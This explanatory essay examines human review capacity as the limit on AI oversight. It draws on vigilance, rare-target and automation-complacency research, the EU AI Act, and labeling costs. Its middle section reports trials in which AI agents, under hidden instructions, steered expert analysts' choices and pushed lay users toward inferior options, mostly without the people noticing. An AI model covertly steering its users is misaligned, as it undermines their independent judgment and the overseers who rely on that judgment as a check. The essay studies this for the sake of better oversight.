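# Human attention as the limiting budget in AI oversight

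## Oversight schemes and the human time they assume

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. These people may label the examples that train a model, grade its answers in tests, approve its actions before they take effect, or go through its records afterwards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity, for which somebody has to assign particular people, train them and give them the power to intervene. Those people can read only so much in a day. The attention budget is the total minutes of careful review they can supply in a given period.

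Reviewing every action an AI agent takes quickly uses up the human time available. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks in many steps by itself, editing files, sending messages and running commands as it goes. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to understand each one and decide whether it is acceptable. Reviewing them all would take 20,000 minutes, or 333 hours, every day. If one person can read carefully for six hours in a working day, which is probably generous, the job would take 56 people.

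An organisation that will not hire 56 people can check fewer actions, check them faster, or let software decide which ones to send to a person (known as escalation). Each option relies on assumptions about the human reviewer.

### Where the judgment goes

Some of the human time goes into training, before a model reaches any user. Developers ask people to mark the better of two answers from a model, which produces a preference label, and then train the model towards the answers people prefer. Training takes a great many of these labels, so the developer needs a large supply of available people. Delays matter little because nobody is waiting for each label, and random mistakes tend to average out across thousands of labels, but mistakes that the labelers share do not. If most of them cannot tell a sound proof from a fluent wrong one, the model learns to write fluent proofs whether or not they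 are sound. The developer also has to assume that labelers still read carefully at the four-hundredth comparison of the week, and that they haven't asked a chatbot which answer is better.

Evaluations, the tests developers and outside examiners use to find out what a model can do, need graders to score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Qualified graders are hard to find, because a question difficult enough to reveal anything about a strong model usually needs an expert to mark it, and experts are few and busy. They may also be weaker than the model. On GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts with PhDs answer roughly 65 percent correctly and the leading model of 2026 about 94 percent, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. This gap matters only when there is no answer key, because the grader then needs either much more time or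 help from another AI, such as a written critique of the answer. A grade given with that help is less independent of AI than it looks.

Approval before an action is the form of oversight most people picture when they hear "human in the loop". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, since a person can still stop a decision before it affects anyone, provided they have enough time to react. The reviewer's availability is therefore a tighter constraint here than in any other form of oversight. The agent sits idle until someone answers, so careful thought delays the work, and the reviewer has to be at the desk, familiar with the task and as alert for the last request of the day as for the first. The reviewer also needs real authority. The EDPS notes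 that operators may hold back from overruling a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right.

An audit takes place after the system has acted. The auditor typically draws an audit sample, a set of items for human checking whether or not anything flagged them, and can take a week to check it if necessary. Auditors therefore don't need to be as readily available, but any harm may already have happened. Their findings mainly help prevent the next failure. Gaube and colleagues describe a "systemic" layer of oversight in which developers study a system's behaviour in aggregate, over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign it. The auditor must still be able to reconstruct what the agent did from its records, and be attentive enough to read them. An auditor who reads an AI-written summary instead of the records also gives up some independence.

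Independence may be the easiest of the four assumptions to take for granted. In 2017 the police force in Durham, England, began using an algorithm that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS recounts that they frequently followed the algorithm's recommendation. The algorithm therefore came close to making decisions it was meant only to support.

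Overseers' competence can also decline. The World Economic Forum article argues that people stay able to judge work by doing it themselves, and that AI is now taking over that work. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and becomes worse at noticing strategic omissions. The argument is plausible, but the lawyer is hypothetical, and the article doesn't measure how fast overseers lose their skill.

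### How to measure a reviewer

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats the overseer's task as signal detection, the problem of telling a signal from noise. Signal detection provides the basic measures. Suppose 100 of the agent's 10,000 daily actions are bad. The base rate, the share of all actions that are bad, is then 1 percent. A reviewer who stops 80 of the 100 has a catch rate of 80 percent. If the reviewer also stops 495 of the 9,900 acceptable actions, the false alarm rate is 5 percent.

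Although both figures sound respectable, only 80 of the 575 actions the reviewer stopped, about one in seven, were bad. If the base rate drops to one in a thousand and the reviewer performs exactly as before, only about one stopped action in sixty is bad. When bad actions are this rare, most of the actions that even a good reviewer stops are false alarms.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which items are bad. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system that selects 30 percent of the women who apply and 40 percent of the men. The supplier's fairness rule requires the women's rate to be at least 80 percent of the men's, and here it is 75 percent. This suggests unfairness, but the overseer may still judge the process fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context. Until people agree on what counts as an unfair decision,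 nobody can compute the share of unfair decisions that an overseer catches.

Where there is no answer key, researchers often use inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent reviewers give the same item the same label. Raw agreement can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. If two reviewers each flag 5 actions out of 100 and have only one flagged action in common, they agree on 92 of the 100, but two people flagging 5 percent at random would agree about 90.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In this example it is 0.16.

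The same person's catch rate also varies. Detection falls as a monitoring session goes on (the vigilance decrement). A reviewer might stop nine bad actions in ten during the first half hour and seven in ten by the end of the second hour. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). Someone who finds 90 percent of the errors in a training set full of them may find a much smaller share when errors turn up once in a thousand items.

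Two further effects come from the reviewer's experience with the machine. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, because it usually works. After seeing 199 harmless actions, the reviewer stops opening the details and approves the two-hundredth unread. Deference means adopting an AI system's position whether or not it is right. A deferring reviewer may read everything, form a doubt, and then drop it because the system's answer sounds confident. Psychologists have studied fatigue and over-trust for decades, and the size of these effects depends a good deal on the task.

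### What a capacity figure leaves out

The amount of review a team can do follows from simple arithmetic:

items reviewed = reviewers × usable minutes per reviewer ÷ minutes per item

Usable minutes are those left in the workday after breaks, meetings and switching between cases. Five reviewers with 360 usable minutes each have an attention budget of 1,800 minutes. At two minutes per action, they can review 900 actions, or 9 percent of the agent's queue of 10,000. To raise that share, a manager can add people, find more usable minutes or cut the time spent on each action, and the last option appears to cost nothing. At twelve seconds per action, the same five people get through 9,000, and the manager can report that people review 90 percent of what the agent does.

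A coverage report would not show how many bad actions the reviewers stop. Suppose 1 percent of actions are bad. If the team carefully reviews 900 actions picked at random, about 9 will be bad, and at a catch rate of 90 percent it will stop about 8. If it instead skims 9,000, its coverage is 90 percent however many of the 90 or so bad actions it catches. If haste cuts the catch rate to 30 percent, the team still stops 27, so skimming is the better use of its time, although 63 bad actions go ahead with a person's approval. If haste cuts the rate to 5 percent, the team stops four or five and would have done better to review 900 carefully.

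Reviewing more items can also lower the catch rate for every item in the queue, including the early ones. Sessions get longer, and reviewers can become more complacent as they approve more items without incident. A better agent does not necessarily make the reviewer's job easier, because its bad actions are rarer and so harder to spot.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, call the resulting condition oversight saturation and warn that it can set in long before any visible failure. They recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They also propose planting known-bad actions in the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers stop. For cases from past activity,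 reviewers with ample time establish the right answers, and the organisation compares these with what people catch under the normal load. The difference measures how much accuracy reviewers lose because of volume, which a capacity formula cannot provide.

### The same assumption in law

Legislators also assume an attentive reviewer. The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, including some used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the European Commission put the share of high-risk systems at 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market. *Article 14*, in the Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret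 its output correctly, override that output in any particular case, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the text calls automation bias. The term covers much of what complacency and deference describe.

The article specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The article sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

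As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, no earlier EU law had named a cognitive bias. They find it odd that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who designs the interface and writes the instructions, when the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls workload, a known cause of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention automation bias, though Laux and Ruschemeier think a court could plausibly read it in. Proof would be difficult, because it is rarely possible to tell from a single bad decision whether bias caused it. They suggest time stamps on oversight decisions as one kind of evidence, and a log of twelve-second approvals would presumably support a claim of bias.

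Article 14 may not require anyone to read all 10,000 actions. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) interprets it as requiring supervision, in which a person can intervene without taking part in every decision. On that reading, the law does not require the 333 hours, but the overseer has to notice which of the 10,000 actions need intervention. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that this works for agents, because the powers listed in Article 14 assume a degree of control over agents that is hard to establish in practice.

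None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and asylum, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*).

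In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in US public-sector rules and warns that policymakers may assume a person is exercising judgment just because one is present.

### Whether a duty to oversee does any good

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a test that an agency can pass by having somebody rubber-stamp the output. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it. Green's first objection is that most of the research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They struggle to tell good algorithmic advice from bad, and when they overrule it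 they often make the result worse. The request is also somewhat circular, since agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the staff to check its predictions.

The second objection follows from the first. If the check does not work, requiring it makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts the blame for failures onto the frontline worker who does the checking. Green's example is Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a man after a facial recognition system falsely matched him. The companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

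Green proposes reversing the burden of proof rather than having governments remove the human. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, show evidence that its form of human oversight works, and win approval through a public process.

There is also a case for requiring human review even where reviewers are mediocre. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan let a computer system accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is not a clean measure of what review added. An error rate of 44 percent is also dreadful for accusations of fraud, but the figures still favor keeping the reviewers.

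Crootof and colleagues add that correcting errors is only one of nine roles a person in the loop might play. The person may also be there to take over in an emergency, slow a process down, give reasons to the people it affects, or bear responsibility. Some of these roles need very little attention. A named official can answer for a decision after looking at the file for ten seconds, for example. Green objects to this arrangement, which makes a person responsible for harm they had no real chance to prevent. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend. Where the role is to stop bad actions, Green's demand for evidence seems right, and the evidence would have to include the share of bad actions reviewers catch at their actual workload.

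## Experiments on fatigue, rare signals and over-trust

Psychologists were measuring how often people miss signals long before AI agents existed. During the Second World War, aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. The crews were well trained and had good reason to care, but *Workload Transition*, a book from the US National Academies, recounts that they missed blips more often as the watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

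### Two hours in front of a clock

Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*, replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face. A pointer moved one step every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps, and the participant, a serviceman on a two-hour watch, had to press a key. Anyone paying attention could see the double jump. It came twelve times in each half hour among about 1,800 movements, a base rate of about 0.7 percent. The men missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. The miss rate changed little after that, reaching 28 percent in the last half hour.

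Because most of the loss came early, moderately shorter shifts gain little. On Mackworth's figures, cutting the watch from two hours to one lowers the average miss rate from about 24 percent to 21, and cutting it to half an hour lowers the rate to 16. Mackworth found that men who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. That schedule would cut the combined attention budget of five reviewers from 1,800 usable minutes to 900, unless they had other useful work for the remaining half hours.

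The clock test shows that performance declines even when people are motivated and the signal is easy to see, but it doesn't show how fast performance would decline in a different job. The decline may be slower when people read an agent's commands, because that is less monotonous than watching a pointer.

### Looking for things that are hardly ever there

The clock test kept the base rate constant and let time pass. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) varied the base rate instead. Volunteers looked for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed about 7 percent of the tools. When one picture in a hundred contained a tool, they missed about 30 percent, even though the tools were no harder to see.

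One reason is that people stop looking sooner. In ABC News' *Why We Keep Looking and Looking for Lost Items* (2010), Wolfe explains that people searching for common things are slow to give up even when nothing is there. When targets are rare, "no" is nearly always the right answer, and searchers start giving it more quickly.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses of rare targets were hasty slips, in which people noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. When people could correct their last response, they caught their mistakes. On this account, an "undo" button would remove most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) then tried the same correction with simulated X-rays of luggage, where targets are harder to make out, and people still missed a large share of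 the rare ones. An undo button seems to help when the target is obvious on a second look, which harmful commands buried in an agent's long log probably are not.

Wolfe and colleagues had already tried several other remedies on the luggage task in 2007. They found that when weapons were rare, volunteers became less willing to answer "weapon", so they missed more weapons but also raised fewer false alarms. Their ability to tell a weapon from a hairdryer did not get worse. The change is partly sensible, because if only one bag in a hundred holds a weapon, a doubtful shape is most likely harmless, and a searcher who wants to be right as often as possible should let it through. It becomes a failure when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, which is usually the reason for the search.

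A short burst of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped. For a while afterwards, people stayed willing to answer "weapon", even though weapons had become rare again and the feedback had stopped. Organisations that plant known-bad actions to measure their reviewers, as the Australian government report suggests, could also use those actions in practice sessions to keep reviewers alert. If each reviewer started the day with 20 practice actions at two minutes each, the practice would take 40 of their 360 usable minutes, or 11 percent.

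However, planting a few familiar kinds of bad action may not be enough. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) used data from a phone game in which players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these each appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these rare items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time. Detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and frequency accounted for most of the differences in detection between items.

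So the frequency of each kind of target matters, as well as the overall base rate. The agent from the previous section takes 10,000 actions a day, of which 100, or 1 percent, are bad. If those 100 fall evenly into ten kinds (a leaked password, a deleted backup and so on), each kind makes up 0.1 percent of the queue, which is ultra-rare by the game's standard. The 27 percent figure is a poor forecast for an office, because the phone game's players were not professional reviewers and had also had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like. It's still a good reason to calculate catch rates separately for each kind of bad action, since reviewers can have a respectable average and still miss every action of one kind.

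### Trusting a machine that usually works

In both lines of research people searched unaided. *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993) tested how well people supervise an automatic system. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a simple flight simulation, in which they steered, managed the fuel and monitored a system that detected and fixed engine faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the participant had to notice and step in.

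Some participants used a system whose reliability stayed constant, and others used one whose reliability switched between high and low. Participants with the constant system caught roughly a third of its failures, while those with the varying system caught roughly four fifths. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, which seems to be how long participants took to form a settled opinion of the system.

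In a second experiment, the researchers removed the steering and fuel tasks. With only the automatic system to watch, people caught its failures efficiently, and variation in its reliability no longer made a difference. Complacency in this study therefore depended on where people directed their attention. When they had three tasks and one seemed to need no help, they attended to the other two, which was reasonable as long as the automation worked.

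In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove either one. Instructions do not prevent automation bias, and neither does putting people in teams. Letting trainees experience the machine's failures for themselves reduced complacency in some studies but did not eliminate it.

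Computer help can even harm skilled readers more than less skilled ones. The Transmitter describes a test in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer help. The six most skilled were worse at detecting difficult cancers with the help.

Much of this evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control rooms, so the exact percentages probably won't hold in other settings. But it is relevant to the AI Act's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias. If telling people about the bias does not prevent it, a warning in the manual will do little to increase the share of errors they catch.

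### Why the remedies differ

A reviewer who lets a bad action through may be tired, may have stopped expecting bad actions, or may be busy with something else because the agent seems fine. The record of the decision looks the same in all three cases, but the organisation has to know the cause before it can respond usefully.

Rest helps with the vigilance decrement, but it does little for a reviewer who returns to the same queue, where one action in a thousand is bad and "approve" is nearly always right. That reviewer needs practice, with feedback, on a mix that contains more bad actions. Neither measure necessarily helps a complacent reviewer, who may be fresh and able to recognise a bad action but isn't looking at the screen. The 1993 experiments suggest removing the competing work in that case. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) instead had people take over the automated task for ten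 minutes partway through, and they caught more of the machine's failures afterwards.

These remedies can also conflict. Removing a reviewer's other duties protects against complacency but leaves them watching one stream for hours, as in Mackworth's experiment. Rotating reviewers between tasks breaks up the watch, but if they do those tasks at the same time, their attention is divided again. Short periods of only review, separated by different work, look like the best compromise, though they take a lot of staff time for each hour of review.

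### An agent that got its opinions from a coin

The people who failed in these experiments missed something or noticed it too late. A reviewer can also fail by reading everything, thinking about it and still letting the machine decide. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial of how often this happens. Anthropic ran the study, in which 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference an intervention made, each worked for about an hour with the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

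The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative called Greenfields, which subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40 percent of them had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it, and had decided it was worth keeping if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The board had not defined productivity.

The analyst therefore had to make several choices on the way to a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options:

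- Productivity could mean crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost.
- The analyst could compare how enrolled and other farms had changed over time (a method called difference-in-differences), or compare their levels after adjusting for other differences between them.
- The estimate could cover only the enrolled farms or the full membership.
- Every farm could count equally, or farms that produced more could count for more.

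A competent analyst could defend either option for each choice. Each choice could also move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese article on the trial. With a threshold of 3 to 4 percent, that was enough to reverse a recommendation.

For each participant and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to adopt that option as its own view and make the strongest honest case for it. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unwelcome results, but it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted that position. The recommendation at the end had a separate coin flip.

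Across the four analytical choices, participants ended up agreeing with the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if it had had no influence. 新智元 reports 92 percent for the measure of productivity, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the method of comparison and 81 for the farms to include.

The 86 percent includes people who would have picked that option anyway. Suppose a share *f* of the choices followed the agent and the others would have been the same regardless. The coin matches those other choices half the time, so overall agreement is *f* + (1 − *f*)/2. Setting this equal to 86 percent gives an *f* of 72 percent. The researchers also estimated an effect of 72 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 60 to 83) by comparing how often people chose an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative.

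Many participants probably had no opinion of their own for the agent to change. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side in 77 percent of the decisions. In 39 percent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

But analysts who did have a view often gave it up. In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6 percent when it agreed. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few cases, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent recommended something else on two of the choices, the analyst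 replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

The effect on the recommendation itself was weaker. 54 percent of participants recommended extending the service when the agent favoured extending it, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured discontinuing it. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.069), so the effect is not statistically significant by the usual 5 percent standard. The study also tested whether the agent pushed people into recommendations that contradicted their own estimates. The estimated effect was 23 percentage points, which was not significant either.

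One explanation is that little was left to decide by then, because once an analyst had an estimate, the board's threshold largely determined the recommendation. From the four earlier coin flips alone, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61 percent from always guessing the more common answer. They had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the 86 percent. Still, it suggests that checking only the final recommendation is too late, because earlier decisions that look like technical details have already largely determined it.

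### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards the researchers asked participants why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without letting them look back at the conversation. In their answers, 77 percent of participants repeated arguments the agent had made, some nearly word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

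The 15 percent figure shows that written justifications are a poor way to detect an AI's influence. A supervisor who read them would find sensible arguments and, in most cases, no trace of the agent. The figure doesn't prove that participants had forgotten where their reasons came from or were hiding it. An analyst who is asked why she measured yield per hectare will naturally give a reason for that choice without saying where she got it. Participants also recalled most of their decisions accurately.

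Confidence was no better as a warning sign. People who had followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence at 71 on average, while those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73. On this scale, 0 meant no better than a coin flip and 100 meant staking one's professional reputation.

An older experiment with estate agents suggests that this also happens without AI. According to The Transmitter, researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents mostly denied it and pointed to the property's features and neighbourhood.

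Expertise offered no clear protection in the Anthropic trial either. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out a moderate benefit from experience, and just under a third of the participants had worked in analysis for two years or less. All had passed a test of causal inference, but they were new to farming, and an agricultural economist might have had firmer opinions about yield.

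### How far the result can be trusted

The researchers registered their analysis plan with the Open Science Framework, a public archive where scientists record what they intend to test, but according to KIberblick they did so only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives an interesting answer. The delay hardly threatens the main result, because the coin flips were random regardless of when the plan was registered, and it is hard to think of a reasonable analysis that would turn 86 percent into 50. It gives more reason for caution about the borderline result on the final recommendation.

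A more serious limitation is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An ordinary agent might lay out both options and leave the choice to the user. As a check, the trial also ran the agent without an assigned preference, and it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so it evidently has preferences of its own. It is less clear how hard it would argue for them, or how often people would then follow.

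The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and none of the choices it randomized had a wrong answer. An analyst who followed the agent in switching from yield per hectare to yield per unit of cost did not make a mistake. The 86 percent therefore measures deference and can't be used to calculate how often people catch an agent's errors. Participants might have resisted an agent that proposed something plainly wrong.

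Another experiment from 2026 did include worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes work by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues on everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. In the experiment, 233 people rated their options before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be best and three to be inferior. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that a person would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, and shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 percent of people still called these advisers helpful.

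So people will also follow an AI towards a worse choice, at least when the choice is personal and the AI is trying to mislead them. Neither experiment tested whether trained analysts would follow an honest agent into a statistical error.

### The analysts who worked without the agent

Giving up the agent would remove its influence, and the Anthropic study has some evidence on the possible drawbacks. Besides the 50 participants in the trial, 11 analysts chose to do the task without AI. Reviewers who did not know who had used the agent looked for serious flaws in method or code. 新智元 reports that they found such flaws in 6 of the 11 analyses done without the agent and in 3 of the 50 done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

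The difference between 55 percent and 6 percent is large, but the analysts who worked alone were not randomly assigned to do so. Analysts who turn down a coding agent may differ from the rest in skill, habits or how much effort they planned to put in, and with 11 people, two or three unusual ones can change the result a great deal. The comparison makes it plausible that the agent prevented errors, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

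### When following the agent makes sense

These figures also support a defence of the analysts. Their adviser knew the data, wrote sound code and gave honest reasons. On a question with two acceptable answers, taking its advice did not lower the quality of their work and left more time for the parts of the task where they could make mistakes. Trusting a good colleague in the same way would not be considered a failure of judgment. Some participants may also have found the argument convincing. Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot distinguish those who were persuaded from those who deferred without being persuaded.

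This seems right as a defence of the individual analyst. It does not work for an organisation that counts the analyst as a check on the agent, because a check is useful only if it can reach a different result from the agent's. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 80 percent of an agent's bad decisions. If she adopts the agent's position 72 percent of the time, whatever its merits, and uses her own judgment on the rest, her catch rate falls to 28 percent of 80, or about 22 percent. People probably defer less to bad decisions than to defensible ones, so the real figure may well be higher. But any deference that ignores the merits lowers the catch rate, even when the reviewer is excellent and the agent is usually right.

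The loss also adds up across organisations. If ten analysts follow the same agent, they will mostly settle the Greenfields questions the same way, since an agent left to itself nearly always picks the same options. Their agreement would look like independent confirmation, and the board would lose what it could have learned from disagreement among analysts with their own habits and prejudices. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus and worry particularly about AI safety research, where the agent's preferences could shape the studies meant to keep AI in check.

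The researchers suggest that agents could make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. KIberblick recommends that people note which way they lean before they write the prompt. This is sensible, but the trial offers only modest support for it, because analysts who had stated a preference first still dropped it 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed. They were also not randomly assigned to state one, so the trial is not a proper test of the remedy. Turner sets a stricter standard, that people should be able to explain how an analysis's conclusions would change under the alternatives before they sign it. An analyst could meet this standard by running the Greenfields numbers for every combination of the four choices, which have two options each and so produce 16 versions. The agent can compute them quickly, but someone still has to decide which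 of them the board should believe.

More time for each case can keep reviewers from skimming, but it would not obviously keep them from deferring to the agent. The analyst who gave way after 40 minutes of preparation was not short of time, and none of the participants had other cases waiting. The surest way to get an independent judgment is to have somebody reach one without the agent, but that takes a lot of time. The unaided analysts typically needed 90 minutes, so five reviewers with 1,800 usable minutes between them could complete 20 analyses a day. If those 11 analysts are representative, about half of the 20 would contain a serious flaw.

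## What labels and expert grading cost

AI developers pay for human judgments that take from three seconds to a full working day. Research papers report enough detail about people, minutes and pay to roughly estimate what these judgments cost. The cost affects how many items get a careful review and whether anyone can afford to have the same item reviewed twice.

### Training labels from 2017 to 2023

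The best-documented figures on training labels come from the early years of preference training, so they are history rather than current prices.

The first judgments took very little time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught programs to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second program that predicts which behavior a person would prefer. The reward model then scored the learning program's behavior, so people had to judge less than 1 percent of it.

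The robots needed about 700 comparisons for each task, and the Atari games needed 5,500. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or 0.7 cents per label. The computing for one game cost about $25. Because labor and computing already cost similar amounts, the researchers saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further.

People had to keep labeling throughout training. When the researchers collected labels only at the beginning, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

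Text takes longer to judge than a two-second clip. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Ranking reduces the reading needed for each comparison, because someone who ranks nine answers reads nine texts and produces 36 pairwise comparisons. But those comparisons are not independent. When the researchers mixed them into the training data as if they were, the reward model fitted the examples too closely and predicted new preferences less well.

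Contractors agreed with each other on the better answer 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77 percent of the time. Most comparisons went to only one contractor "for cost reasons", so the data didn't capture most of the disagreement.

The labels were still good value. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Training the largest InstructGPT model on the human data took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3.

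OpenAI paid for more detailed judgments in mathematics. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), labelers marked each step of a model's solution as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and stopped at the first mistake. They produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the most of the labelers' time, the researchers mainly showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had reached a wrong answer, so each was sure to contain a mistake the reward model had missed.

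Lightman and colleagues estimate that choosing solutions this way made each label worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones. They used their largest reward model instead of people to label solutions for smaller models, because collecting human labels several times over would have cost too much. The estimate is therefore based on a simulation, though it is plausible.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its model of the same name, describes an even larger set of 1,418,091 comparisons. The average example was about 800 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 600 words. At 240 words a minute, reading one takes two and a half minutes, and reading them all takes about 59,000 hours, a year's work for nearly 40 people. The labelers also wrote the prompts, so the total time may be higher.

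Meta's labelers recorded how much better the preferred answer was. On safety comparisons, the reward model matched the human choice 94 percent of the time when one answer was "significantly better", but only 55 percent of the time, barely above chance, when the difference was negligible. As the Llama models improved, their answers became harder to tell apart, so labelers spent a larger share of their time on close comparisons that did little to improve the reward model.

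### Labels written by AI

A reward model gets more use out of each human label, but people still have to supply the labels. In December 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a method in which a model does much of the labeling. People write a list of principles. The model revises its own answers to fit the principles, then judges which of two answers fits them better. In the original work, these judgments replaced human preference labels for harmlessness, but people still labeled answers for helpfulness.

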